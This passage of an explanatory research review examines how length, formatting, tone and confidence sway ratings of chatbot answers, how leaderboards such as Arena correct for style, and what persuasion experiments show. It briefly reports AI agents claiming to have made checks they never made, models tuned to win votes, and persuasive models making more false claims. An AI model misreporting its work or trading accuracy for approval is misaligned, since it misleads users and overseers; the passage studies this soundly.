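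Until someone runs that experiment, raters' views are a serious confounder, a factor other than the answer's quality that can distort the result. Based on figures from Stray and colleagues, the balanced answer would average about 0.69 and either one-sided answer about 0.61 if equal numbers of raters were on each side. But if more than about 78% of raters were on one side, an answer that argued for that side would score higher than the balanced one. A person alone with a chatbot is an audience entirely on one side, so an answer that agrees with them has an advantage.

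## Length and formatting

The blunt answer about the mouldy loaf is ten words long and has no bold type, bullet points or headings, and raters may rate it lower for that. Chen and colleagues' participants preferred longer answers and thought them more factual. But length is harder to separate from content than warmth is, because a writer who shortens an answer usually cuts some of the reasons along with the padding.

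### Longer explanations, more confidence

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments that varied both the length and the confidence of AI explanations. This is the research on confident wording that UC Irvine described. In the experiment on length, 179 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. Some got academic multiple-choice questions answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2, and others got trivia questions answered by a version of GPT-4o. Between 50% and 63% of the answers in each set were correct.

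Each model first chose its answer and then wrote explanations of different lengths for it. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. The short ones had medians of 24 to 34 words, after the researchers told the model to use as few words as possible. The briefest version, at about nine words, stated only the answer and how sure the model was.

People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident in answers with no explanation. The researchers measured the strength of the evidence for each difference with a Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the data are if there is a difference than if there is none. It was 25 for long explanations against short ones, and over 100 for short explanations against none. The Bayes factors don't measure how much confidence rose.

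Long explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, participants' confidence ratings favoured the right one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with bare answers, compared with 50% for guessing. The Bayes factor (0.23) is moderate evidence of no real difference between the two. On the same sets of questions, the models' internal probabilities favoured the right answer 75% to 78% of the time.

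Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people processed the explanations superficially and used length as a cue to accuracy. Participants may also have lacked the knowledge to do more. They answered the multiple-choice questions themselves after seeing the model's answers, and when they chose a different answer they were right only 33% of the time. People who can't assess the reasons given for an answer may still be reassured that there are some. This makes sense with human speakers, who often struggle to explain a guess, but a language model can write a fluent explanation for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one.

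Wording was more useful than length when it matched the model's confidence in its answer. The researchers selected the judgments in which an uncertain explanation happened to accompany a low-confidence answer, or a confident explanation a high-confidence answer. In that subset, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones than people who had seen the models' ordinary explanations.

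The comparison between long and short explanations is the most relevant to blunt style. The ten-word answer about the loaf gives a reason (mould spreads below the surface), so it resembles the short explanations more than the bare answers. The experiment suggests that people would believe it somewhat less than a paragraph on how mould grows. But the paragraph would also contain more information, and the experiment does not separate the effect of that information from that of word count.

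### Do longer answers expose mistakes?

Experiments that add explanations to AI advice have found mixed effects, even though more reasoning gives readers more chances to catch an error. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people followed correct advice 74.6% of the time when it came with an explanation and 69.9% when it did not. They overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with an explanation and 40.0% without one, which is no clear difference. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations increased reliance mostly when the AI was wrong. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people found explanations of the AI's verdict more useful than none but relied on the AI about as much either way.

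Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested length more directly in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, asking 24 people to judge whether 15 AI answers to critical-thinking questions were correct. The answers ran from 42 to 150 words. In seven of them, the researchers had left the reasoning intact but planted a wrong conclusion. People recognised an estimated 54% of the medium-length wrong answers, compared with 25% of the short ones and 31% of the long ones.

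The seven wrong answers were spread over three lengths, with only two or three at each, so people may have caught more mistakes in the medium-length answers because those mistakes were easier to spot. The margins of error also overlap. An effect of length is still plausible, since a very short answer gives little to check and a long one is tiring to check.

Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, had a much larger sample of 304 people, who stated how strongly they believed a claim before and after reading an AI response. Detailed responses in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs the most. The researchers defined detail as the number of facts, statistics and cited sources, however, so people who moved further after a detailed response had been given more evidence. (Persuasion experiments also find that the number of claims matters.)

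### Padding

The most direct way to test the effect of length is to add words without adding content. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023) did this in a randomised trial with ten reviews of scientific papers. The researchers wrote a "uselessly elongated" version of each review and asked people to rate the quality of one version or the other. According to Steyvers and colleagues' summary, people found the longer reviews more persuasive and informative. The trial shows that length alone can make people rate a text more highly. However, humans rather than AI wrote the reviews, and participants rated their quality, not whether their claims were true.

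Expert ratings of medical answers give mixed evidence on whether the same happens with accuracy. In *Guideline-Concordant Answer Quality of Five Large Language Models on Indication Criteria*, which concerns hip replacement, each doubling of an answer's length multiplied the odds of a higher accuracy rating by about 16. In *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, length was unrelated to rated accuracy, and longer answers scored slightly lower for completeness and overall quality.

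The hip answers were much shorter than those in the spinal study, averaging 62 words for GPT-4 and 78 for GPT-4o, compared with averages of 294 to 462. Lengthening an answer from 60 words to 120 may be more likely to add something a patient needs to know than lengthening one from 300 to 460. Neither study varied length deliberately, so the longer hip answers could have been more accurate or only looked more accurate.

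### How much of the length effect is information?

If longer answers tell people more, a preference for them may be sensible. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, develop this argument by splitting the quality that a judge sees in an answer into two parts. Desirability is the probability that the judge will accept the answer, which depends on qualities such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity, and not on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which tends to grow with length. They assume that perceived quality is proportional to the sum:

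quality ∝ desirability + information mass

The researchers estimate information mass with conditional entropy, which roughly measures how much of the text a reader could not have predicted from the question and the words so far. Repetition adds no information under this measure. To test the idea, they pasted an answer from GPT-4 three times in a row. GPT-4, acting as the judge, preferred the original, and it also preferred ordinary answers to ones filled with broad, unrelated details. So a longer answer does not automatically win, at least when the padding is this crude.

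Hu and colleagues also collected human judgments. They asked GPT-4 for concise answers and for detailed ones. People compared both kinds with GPT-4's standard answers, which averaged 363 words, and then with answers written to fall within a similar range of lengths to the ones being judged.

| Instruction to GPT-4 | People preferred it to the standard answer | People preferred it to an answer of similar length |
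|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 29.6% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 56.0% |

Matching the lengths cut the gap between concise and detailed answers from about 51 percentage points to 26. The concise answers still lost most of their comparisons, which might mean that GPT-4 left out things people wanted. But the matching was loose: each range spanned 200 words, so a 50-word answer could still be compared with a 180-word one.

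By this argument, a rater who prefers a long answer because it is more useful is not at fault. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) similarly cautions that human preferences may never be wholly independent of length, partly because users sometimes ask for detail. A developer who trained a model to ignore length completely might therefore also teach it to ignore substance.

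A rater who believes a long answer because it is long is still making a mistake. Entropy measures how much information an answer contains, not whether it is true, so invented statistics add to information mass just as real ones do. Desirability doesn't correct for this, because it depends on what the judge accepts, and a judge can accept a falsehood. People also don't always want more information. When the question was whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 chose an answer of over 500 words, while people chose a much shorter one.

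*One Bias After Another* (2026) proposes a stricter standard for reward models. Length should make no difference to the score when correctness is the same, though it may matter otherwise, so that wordiness alone never lifts a wrong answer over a right one. Many people who prefer longer answers would meet this standard, but the participants in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues would not. Their estimates of accuracy rose with the length of the explanation, even though the answer, and so its correctness, had not changed.

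### Bold type, lists and emojis

Layout should be easier to study because it can change while the content stays the same. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, examined 49,865 cases in which visitors to a public chatbot-comparison site chose between two answers. For each feature they tested, they also built 200 pairs of answers identical except for that feature and had GPT-4 Turbo pick the better one. An unbiased judge would pick the version with the feature about half the time.

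| Feature | Answers people chose | Answers people rejected | GPT-4 Turbo picked the version with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length | 192 words | 160 words | – |
| Contains a list | 38.8% | 31.7% | 75.8% |
| Contains bold type | 7.6% | 4.5% | 89.5% |
| Contains an exclamation mark | 18.5% | 15.8% | 80.5% |
| Contains an emoji | 0.7% | 0.6% | 86.8% |
| Contains a link | 1.2% | 1.1% | 87.3% |

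The first two columns of figures describe people, and the last describes an AI judge. Only the last isolates formatting, because people never saw the matched pairs. The answers people chose may have had more lists because better models used more lists. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) reduces this problem by adjusting for which model wrote each answer, in 137,113 comparisons from a French site. Answers with one standard deviation more bold type had 19% higher odds of winning, which would raise an even chance to about 54%. This advantage is modest, and answers with more bold type may still be better organised.

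The length gap also varies between datasets of human choices. In Zhang and colleagues' data, chosen answers were 20% longer than rejected ones, but in the data analysed in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), the difference was under 2%.

AI judges can have much stronger formatting preferences than people, and these vary between judges. Of six openly available preference models that Zhang and colleagues tested, five picked the version with bold text at least 77% of the time, and the sixth 37.5% of the time. One model picked the version with emojis in 97% of pairs, and another in 15%.

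### Passing the bias on

Zhang and colleagues then tested how easily a reward model learns to score formatted answers higher. They started with about 71,600 pairs of answers that GPT-4 had scored and removed the answers containing bold type or lists. They then added a few pairs in which the preferred answer had this formatting and the rejected answer was the same text without it.

| Share of added pairs | Picks the bold version | Picks the version with a list |
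|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% (about 100 pairs) | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% (about 250 pairs) | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% (about 500 pairs) | 88.0% | 77.5% |

About 100 added pairs were enough to give the reward model a clear preference for lists. With 200 test pairs, the small rise in its preference for bold type after 100 added pairs could be chance, but the rise after 500 could not. The added pairs all favored the same kind of formatting, and only formatting could explain the choice. Human choices are far noisier, so the experiment shows how sensitive a reward model is to such pairs, but not how much bias ordinary raters pass on.

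Chatbots trained on these reward models used more bold type and lists, even when the reward model had no added pairs. The increase was larger when the chatbot kept producing new answers for scoring during training. Zhang and colleagues explain that it is easier to raise a score by adding formatting than by improving the content.

They also reduced the bias toward formatting by training the reward model to give formatting its own separate score, which they could then discard. This cut the preference for bold type from 89.0% to 54.5%, with little or no loss on a standard test of reward models. Deleting every pair with formatted answers removed 57% of the data and produced a worse reward model.

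### Does layout make an answer believable?

People can like bullet points without trusting them more. In a trial outside AI, *Risk communication in tables versus text*, about 2,300 people read health evidence either in a table called a fact box or in prose. Their trust in the evidence averaged 3.56 out of 5 with the table and 3.59 with the prose. The table did not make them feel significantly better informed either. A trial of this size would probably have detected even a fairly small effect on trust.

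*Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (2024) suggests the opposite. The researchers watched 16 people use an AI assistant for help with software and concluded that 14 of them assumed the answer was correct because it was well formatted. However, no participant saw a badly formatted version for comparison. One participant praised the "step-by-step sort of directions", which involve content as well as layout.

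Two experiments kept the information the same and changed where it seemed to come from. *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* compared a chatbot, a voice assistant and an online encyclopedia, with 1,222 participants. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026), in *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, showed 405 people health claims as a ChatGPT conversation, an article or a forum post, and kept length and structure as similar as they could. False claims seemed more credible from ChatGPT or the forum than in the article. Presentation can therefore affect belief, but these experiments varied the medium, so they provide little evidence on whether a chatbot should use headings.

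People may not know which layouts help them. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six ways of presenting a model's reasoning. Participants preferred formats that set out a plan or broke the problem into parts, but a simpler step-by-step account was better for checking the answer. With the preferred formats, participants more often flagged sound reasoning as faulty, and they reported high trust and little willingness to verify.

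Length probably affects perceived accuracy, at least when the extra words look like reasons and the reader can't evaluate them, though this may not hold in every setting. In the flood-barrier experiment, Yazan and colleagues found that people who happened to receive longer answers were no more persuaded than others in the same group. The evidence on layout is mostly about how much an answer is liked, and much of it comes from AI judges.

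None of these experiments isolated the effect of length or layout on whether a chatbot seems honest or neutral. A ten-word answer might seem candid because it has no room for evasion, or evasive because it leaves so much out. Stray and colleagues could have tested how layout affects perceived neutrality by also showing their political answers with the bold type and headings left in.

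## How preference leaderboards control for style

If voters like long answers with plenty of lists, a model that replies briefly in plain prose will rank lower than it should, given its knowledge. Since 2024, the people who run public leaderboards have tried to correct for this by estimating how much each stylistic feature helps an answer win and subtracting that effect from the models' scores. These corrections cover length and formatting, but usually not a cool tone, a lack of hedges or open disagreement.

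### From votes to ratings

The best-known leaderboard belongs to Arena, a website that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley launched in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later turned into a company. According to *Chatbot Arena* (2024), a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the answer they prefer. The site then reveals the models' names. Only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

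A simple tally of wins would overrate a model that happened to meet weak opponents. The Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for turning paired comparisons into ratings. It gives each model a strength, β, and assumes that the chance of model A beating model B depends only on the difference between their strengths:

chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + e^−(βA − βB))

Two equally strong models each win half the time, and a model whose strength is 1 point higher than its opponent's wins 73% of the time. A computer estimates the strengths by finding the values that make the recorded votes most probable. This is a form of logistic regression, a standard technique for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. Each vote is one row of data, with a 1 for the model on the left of the screen, a −1 for the model on the right and a 0 for every other model. The regression predicts whether the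 model on the left won.

Since votes come without reasons, a win earned by length raises a model's strength as much as one earned by accuracy.

### Adding style to the equation

LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, an August 2024 post by the research group that then ran the site, explains how it added style to the regression. LMSYS measured the length of each answer in tokens (the words and fragments of words that models process) and counted its headings, lists and pieces of bold type. For a single feature, the equation becomes:

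chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + e^−(βA − βB + γs))

Here s is how much more of the feature A's answer has than B's, and γ is how much the feature helps an answer win. The regression estimates γ and all the models' strengths together. If a model loses partly because its answers are usually short, controlling for length raises its estimated strength.

LMSYS does not use the plain difference in length for s. It divides the difference by the total:

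(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

For answers of 500 and 520 tokens, this gives −20/1,020, or about −0.02. For answers of 20 and 40 tokens, it gives −20/60, or about −0.33. The same 20-token gap counts 17 times as much between the short answers because one is twice as long as the other. The two answers about the mouldy loaf have 10 and 25 words, so the figure for the blunt one is −15/35, or about −0.43, which is a large difference in length by this measure.

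LMSYS then "normalizes" the result, without defining the term in its post. In a regression like this, normalizing usually means subtracting the feature's average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how much the feature typically varies. This puts length, lists, headings and bold type on a common scale, which is LMSYS's stated reason for normalizing. If LMSYS did this, one unit of length is one standard deviation of the proportional difference, not one token or a doubling of length.

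With all four features in the equation, LMSYS estimated a coefficient (γ) of 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold type. If two models are equally strong and one gives an answer that is one unit longer, that answer's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + e^−0.249), or 56%. The Arena converts strengths into chess-like ratings, and in chess a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. If Arena points are on the same scale, one extra unit of length has the same effect as a lead of about 43 points, compared with about 5 for lists, 4 for headings and 3 for bold type.

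Each coefficient depends on which other features are in the equation. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so without a term for length, the list coefficient reflected the effects of both. The length coefficient could likewise reflect the effect of something LMSYS did not measure, such as the number of useful facts.

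### How the ranking changed

LMSYS had been hearing complaints that its leaderboard ranked GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, too high and Anthropic's Claude models too low. When LMSYS controlled for style, GPT-4o-mini fell and the Claude models rose.

| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
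| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini shared sixth place before style control and were as many as 14 places apart after it. On the prompts that LMSYS classed as hard, Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th and GPT-4o-mini fell from 4th to 11th.

Ranks can make these changes look bigger than they are, because a few points can move a model past several others when many have similar scores. The new order matched users' complaints better, but users had formed their impressions by reading the same kinds of answers, so the agreement is only modest evidence that the correction worked.

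### Tone

A friendly answer can win votes without being longer or having more lists. In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues) added emojis and tone to the Arena's equation. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash classified the chatbot's tone in each conversation into one of five categories, from very negative to very positive.

They also published how often answers in each tone beat answers in another. These are the results for neutral and very positive answers.

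| Opponent's tone | Neutral answer won | Very positive answer won |
|---|---|---|
| Very negative | 46% | 57% |
| Negative | 64% | 78% |
| Neutral | – | 64% |
| Positive | 41% | 55% |
| Very positive | 36% | – |

Neutral answers lost to every other tone except the mildly negative one. Chen, Chiang and colleagues suggest that voters may find neutral answers disengaged. The researchers were surprised that very negative answers did so well, and suspect that many were responses to users who had asked for insults ("Roast me"). If so, those voters were rewarding the chatbot for following instructions, and the result is weak evidence of how voters judge harshness they didn't ask for.

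A blunt answer could be classified as negative or neutral, the two least successful categories. The instructions to Gemini describe a negative tone as "slightly dismissive" and "mildly critical", and a neutral one as "calm, factual, straightforward, objective" with minimal emotion. The classification therefore assumes that an unemotional tone is a sign of objectivity, which is the assumption that needs testing. A calm text can argue for only one side, as GPT-5.4's declarative answers did in the study by Stray and colleagues. So the losses of neutral answers do not show that voters dislike objectivity, and no voter said which answer seemed more objective.

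The table also exaggerates the effect of tone, because it compares answers without controlling for their length or which models wrote them. In the full regression, the coefficient was 0.0285 for a very positive tone and −0.0258 for a neutral tone. If each coefficient compares answers that have the tone with answers that don't, a very positive answer would beat a neutral one from an equally strong model about 51% of the time. The figure would be somewhat higher if the researchers standardised the tones, but probably still well below 64%. Length mattered far more, with a coefficient of 0.238.

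Some of the penalty for a neutral tone may be a penalty for brevity. When the researchers removed the length and formatting controls from the model, the neutral coefficient went from −0.0258 to −0.0463. The emoji coefficient was slightly negative and close to zero in both versions.

### Llama 4 Maverick

The analysis of tone came out in the same month as a dispute about a model that seemed made to please voters. Meta had entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick in the Arena, where it ranked near the top, but released a different version to the public. The Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later said in a podcast interview quoted by Willison that the released model ranked lower because it had no such tuning.

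When Chen, Chiang and colleagues controlled for formatting, length, emojis and tone together, the experimental Maverick and xAI's Grok 3 fell in the ranking. Anthropic's Claude 3.7, whose style they describe as more subdued, rose. This suggests that style accounted for part of Maverick's success. Its emojis probably didn't help, given their coefficient, but its long and cheerful answers could have.

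A developer can also benefit from voters' taste in style without training a model on it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critique by researchers at Cohere Labs, Princeton, Stanford and elsewhere, argued that some companies could privately test many versions of a model on the Arena and publish only the best score. It counted 27 versions that Meta had tested before releasing Llama 4. If voters like friendliness, choosing the higher-scoring of a friendly version and a blunt one means choosing the friendly one.

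Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, estimates that billions of dollars of investment are judged partly by these scores. In its reply to a paper criticizing the leaderboard, the Arena disputed several figures unrelated to style, such as the share of open models on the leaderboard, which the paper put at 8.8% and the Arena at 40.9%.

The rules on what a company can publish have since become stricter. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a company that offers early access to a model must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If a company tests a model anonymously and then releases it, the score stays "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. These rules should prevent a repeat of the Maverick episode, but companies may still test several versions before choosing one. Style control reduces the reward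 for choosing the wordiest version, but it reduces the reward for choosing the warmest only if the equation includes tone.

### Two other leaderboards

LMSYS had a precedent in AlpacaEval, a leaderboard on which an AI judge compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), Dubois and colleagues estimated what the judge would have preferred if both answers had been equally long. They fitted a regression with a term for the difference in length, then set that term to zero and recalculated each model's win rate.

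Their length term, which LMSYS gives as tanh(d/σ), differs from the Arena's. Here d is the difference in length and σ is its standard deviation. The tanh function flattens out, so once one answer is much longer than the other, more words barely change the correction. A difference of one standard deviation counts as 0.76, two as 0.96 and three as 0.995.

Controlling for length raised AlpacaEval's correlation with the Arena's ranking from 0.94 to 0.98. This is good evidence that AlpacaEval's AI judge favoured length more than the Arena's human voters did, because correcting for length brought the two rankings closer together. But those voters also favoured length, and the Arena did not yet control for style. The higher correlation therefore shows that the corrected AlpacaEval predicts human votes better, but it doesn't show that AlpacaEval measures quality independently of style.

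Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard based on votes people cast during ordinary conversations. The company's chat application occasionally shows a second answer from another model, and users can prefer one answer or call both good or both bad. Answers 2,000 tokens shorter than the alternative won 20% of the time, while those 2,000 tokens longer won 67%.

Scale AI controls for length, Markdown formatting (such as headings, lists and bold type) and loading time. Users tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that they may have unconsciously taken the wait as a sign of careful thought, but acknowledges that there could be another explanation.

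With all the controls on, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place to fourth and OpenAI's GPT-5 Chat rose from second to first. Controlling for Markdown alone moved OpenAI's o3 from ninth to fifth. This correction is clearly justified because the API Scale AI used did not consistently return o3's answers with formatting, so voters may have marked o3 down for a plain layout that had nothing to do with its reasoning. With every control applied, o3 was back in ninth place.

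Scale AI compares length by the raw difference in token count, so its equation makes the same adjustment for answers of 20 and 40 tokens as for answers of 500 and 520. It makes almost no adjustment for the two answers about the loaf, which are only 15 words apart, while the Arena's equation adjusts for them substantially. A model that often answers in only a sentence or two could therefore gain more from style control on one leaderboard than on the other, even if voters treated it identically on both.

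### When the correction removes merit

All these corrections rely on existing model answers, whose lengths were not randomly assigned. A longer answer may win because padding makes it look thorough, or because it contains something useful.

Votes alone can't show whether longer answers win because they are more useful or because their length impresses voters. In an invented example, model A always gives one more good reason than model B, which makes its answers one unit longer, and voters prefer A 56% of the time. Longer answers win just as often elsewhere in the data, also because they contain more reasons. The regression gives length a coefficient of 0.249, which explains all of A's extra wins. The controlled leaderboard therefore rates the two models as equal, and A loses the 43 points it earned by being more useful. The same votes would produce the same correction if A's extra words were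 padding that impressed voters, and in that case the correction would be right.

LMSYS acknowledges the problem, giving the example of a reasoning question, where setting out the steps makes an answer both longer and better. If longer answers contain more information, as Hu and colleagues argue, this could happen with many other kinds of question. LMSYS also points out that what counts as a confounder is partly a matter of interpretation. There is good reason to remove the effect of a clear layout when comparing how often models are right, but not when comparing how pleasant they are to use.

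Scale AI's control for loading time raises the same difficulty. Some models are slow because they work through a problem at length before they answer. Controlling for loading time alone moved the "thinking" version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second place to seventh, while the ordinary version fell only to fourth. But Scale AI found that extended thinking helped on difficult prompts, so the control may have removed some of the benefit of thinking along with any false impression that the delay created. That loss may be small, because most of Scale AI's prompts were easy enough for thinking to make little difference.

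Andy Liu (2026) tried to separate style from quality by looking at contests between evenly matched models. His personal analysis covers about 98,000 Arena votes and 11 style features, including word count, bold type and paragraphs. Given one winning and one losing case, a model using only these features ranked the winning case higher 65.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This fell to 58.5% when the two models' overall win rates were within five percentage points of each other. The coefficient for word count was 0.58 in mismatched contests and 0.14 in these closer ones.

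Much of the raw advantage of longer answers therefore seems to come from stronger models writing more. The Arena's equation already allows for this, because it estimates each model's strength alongside the effect of length. Liu's conclusion that formatting decides the winner between evenly matched models is stronger than the evidence supports, since 58.5% is not far above guessing. Two models that are equally good overall can also differ greatly in how well they answer a particular question, and the better answer may have more paragraphs.

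Randomised trials would give stronger evidence of how style affects votes, and LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run some. Formatting would be simple to test, because the site could show some voters an answer with bold type and lists and show others the same answer in plain text. Length would be harder, because someone would have to shorten each answer and check that no information was lost.

### What the Arena shows in 2026

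The Arena's main text leaderboard now shows the style-controlled ranking by default, according to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, an independent tracker that recorded the setting in October 2026. The uncontrolled version still exists, and the past rankings that the Arena released in April 2026 include both versions for text, images, documents and web search.

The right correction may depend on what the models are being used for. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that in August 2025 the site made the ordinary Bradley-Terry ranking the default for web search, because style affected those votes differently from votes on ordinary chat. The changelog also shows that voters respond to things other than style. In May 2026, Arena began using some votes from conversations that had started with a single model. Voters in these conversations favoured the answer on the left and models from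 the same company as the earlier answers, and Arena added a term to the equation for each of these preferences.

Exact coefficients for 2026 do not appear to be public. LMArena (2025), as the company then called itself, reported that the influence of style had been fairly stable over time, but it showed the coefficients only in charts. In the two sets published as numbers, the coefficient for length changed little, from 0.249 in August 2024 to 0.238 in April 2025. The dataset the company released in July 2025 contains token and Markdown counts for style control, but no measure of tone. It is therefore unclear how far the Arena carried out the promise in its April 2025 analysis to extend control for tone to every category.

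In July 2026, the Arena introduced a more direct way to deal with attractive but wrong answers. It extracts factual claims from a sample of contests and has AI search agents estimate the probability that each claim is true. The answer with the higher average wins on factuality. Users can turn on a ranking that weights this result at 25% and people's votes at 75%. By then, the system had checked more than two million claims, and about 87% of those from text conversations were true.

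Models that people preferred were only slightly more factual. For example, voters generally preferred Anthropic's models, while OpenAI's newest ones made fewer false claims. The Arena doesn't consider rewarding style a mistake in itself, since good presentation helps people, but style can hide errors. Checking the claims addresses that risk without assuming that length or formatting is the cause.

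This method favours short answers, although voters prefer long ones. An answer with one true claim averages 100%, while an answer with nine true claims and one false one averages 90%, so the short answer wins on factuality even if the long one is more helpful. An answer that makes no checkable claims never loses. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) gives this as a reason not to set the weight at 100%, because a model could get a perfect record by telling people nothing. Visitors also have to switch on the factuality ranking themselves.

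### Hedging and honesty

None of these leaderboards controls for hedging. The Arena has controlled for length, formatting and, in the 2025 analysis, emojis and tone. AlpacaEval controls for length, and Scale AI controls for length, formatting and loading time. If voters reward a model for sounding certain, its score still includes that reward with style control on. Liu's analysis included a hedging score, but the write-up does not give its result. In the same analysis, a sycophancy score had no significant effect on which model won, although a score based on basic features of the text could easily miss agreement in neutral prose.

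Adding a term for hedges would not be difficult. LMSYS noted in 2024 that its equation could include almost any feature, such as words associated with refusals, and LMArena published the code for its rankings in December 2025. Interpreting the result would be harder than for bold type, because a hedge changes what an answer claims. Suppose one model uses "probably" only for uncertain answers and another never uses it. A correction that treated hedges as style would give both the same credit for wording, even though only the first model's wording shows users which answers to check.

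The factuality ranking could help here if it scored a claim hedged with "I think" differently from a flat statement. The Arena describes the ranking as a way to capture the harm of confident misstatements, but doesn't explain how the ranking treats hedged claims. Its examples of checkable claims are all unhedged.

Even with a perfect correction for style, these votes would not measure honesty. A voter can suspect that an answer is evasive and still choose it because it is useful, or think an answer is candid and reject it because it is too short. The Arena's closest thing to a measure of honesty is the Alignment Index, which it introduced in October (Arena, 2026) and which does not use votes. The index covers 90,000 sessions in which AI agents carried out tasks, and records failures such as agents claiming to have made checks they never made.

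## What persuasion experiments show about style and content

Persuasion experiments measure whether people change their minds, while leaderboard votes record which answer they like. Researchers ask participants for their opinion before and after a conversation with a chatbot, then compare the change with that of people who had no persuasive conversation. This method works even if participants don't know what convinced them. If a cool, factual manner makes one-sided arguments look objective, it should also make them more convincing.

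### Facts against stories

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 adults in the UK discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. The model argued for a position the researchers had chosen, and participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers also randomly assigned the model one of eight strategies.

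The basic instruction, to be as persuasive as possible, moved opinion by 8.34 points. An instruction to focus on facts and evidence moved it by 10.60 points, more than any other strategy. Some gentler approaches did significantly worse than the basic instruction, including deep canvassing, in which a persuader draws out the listener's experiences without judging them, and recasting the argument to fit the listener's moral values.

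The most impersonal strategy therefore worked best, but it changed the content of the arguments as well as their style. Under it, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other strategies. Across the eight strategies, each extra claim was associated with a further 0.30 points of persuasion. Eight strategies are too few to estimate this relationship precisely, and the correlation of .76 could plausibly be anything from .05 to .99. But in a wider analysis of all the randomised conditions, more claims also went with more persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect.

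Other features mattered less than people had feared. Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring the arguments to the individual added 0.43 points, and that a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with a gain of 1.59 points.

### More persuasive, less accurate

An AI fact-checker rated 81% of the models' claims accurate, and its scores correlated at .84 with those of professional fact-checkers. But changes that made the models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate.

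| Change to the model | Persuasion (points) | Share of claims that were accurate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | +3.50 | −12.5 |
| A reward model picks the most persuasive reply | +2.32 | −2.2 |
| Training on successful persuasive conversations | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| Instruction to invent information | −0.73 (not significant) | −2.5 |

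This reward model predicted how much a reply would change someone's opinion, not whether people would like it. The results for the reward model and for training on past conversations come from open models, which the researchers could modify themselves.

When the researchers told one of Meta's Llama models to invent information, it persuaded people no better than the same model with the ordinary instruction to use facts. This was a weak test, because the instruction to invent raised the share of false claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But the researchers also found no sign that false claims made a condition more persuasive once they accounted for the total number of claims. The false claims look more like a by-product of asking for many facts, since a model prompted for more and more of them may start to include less well-supported ones.

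Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a chatbot combining the most persuasive features would move opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition they tested. Conversations with those features contained 22.1 claims, 29.7% of them false, while the average conversation contained 5.6 claims, 16.0% of them false. A user would get roughly seven false claims instead of one, and 16 true ones instead of five. If each claim really adds 0.30 points, the extra claims would account for about 5 of the 6.5 extra points.

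### Why the AI beat expert debaters

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The humans included professional canvassers and 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win a £1,000 prize. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a human or an AI.

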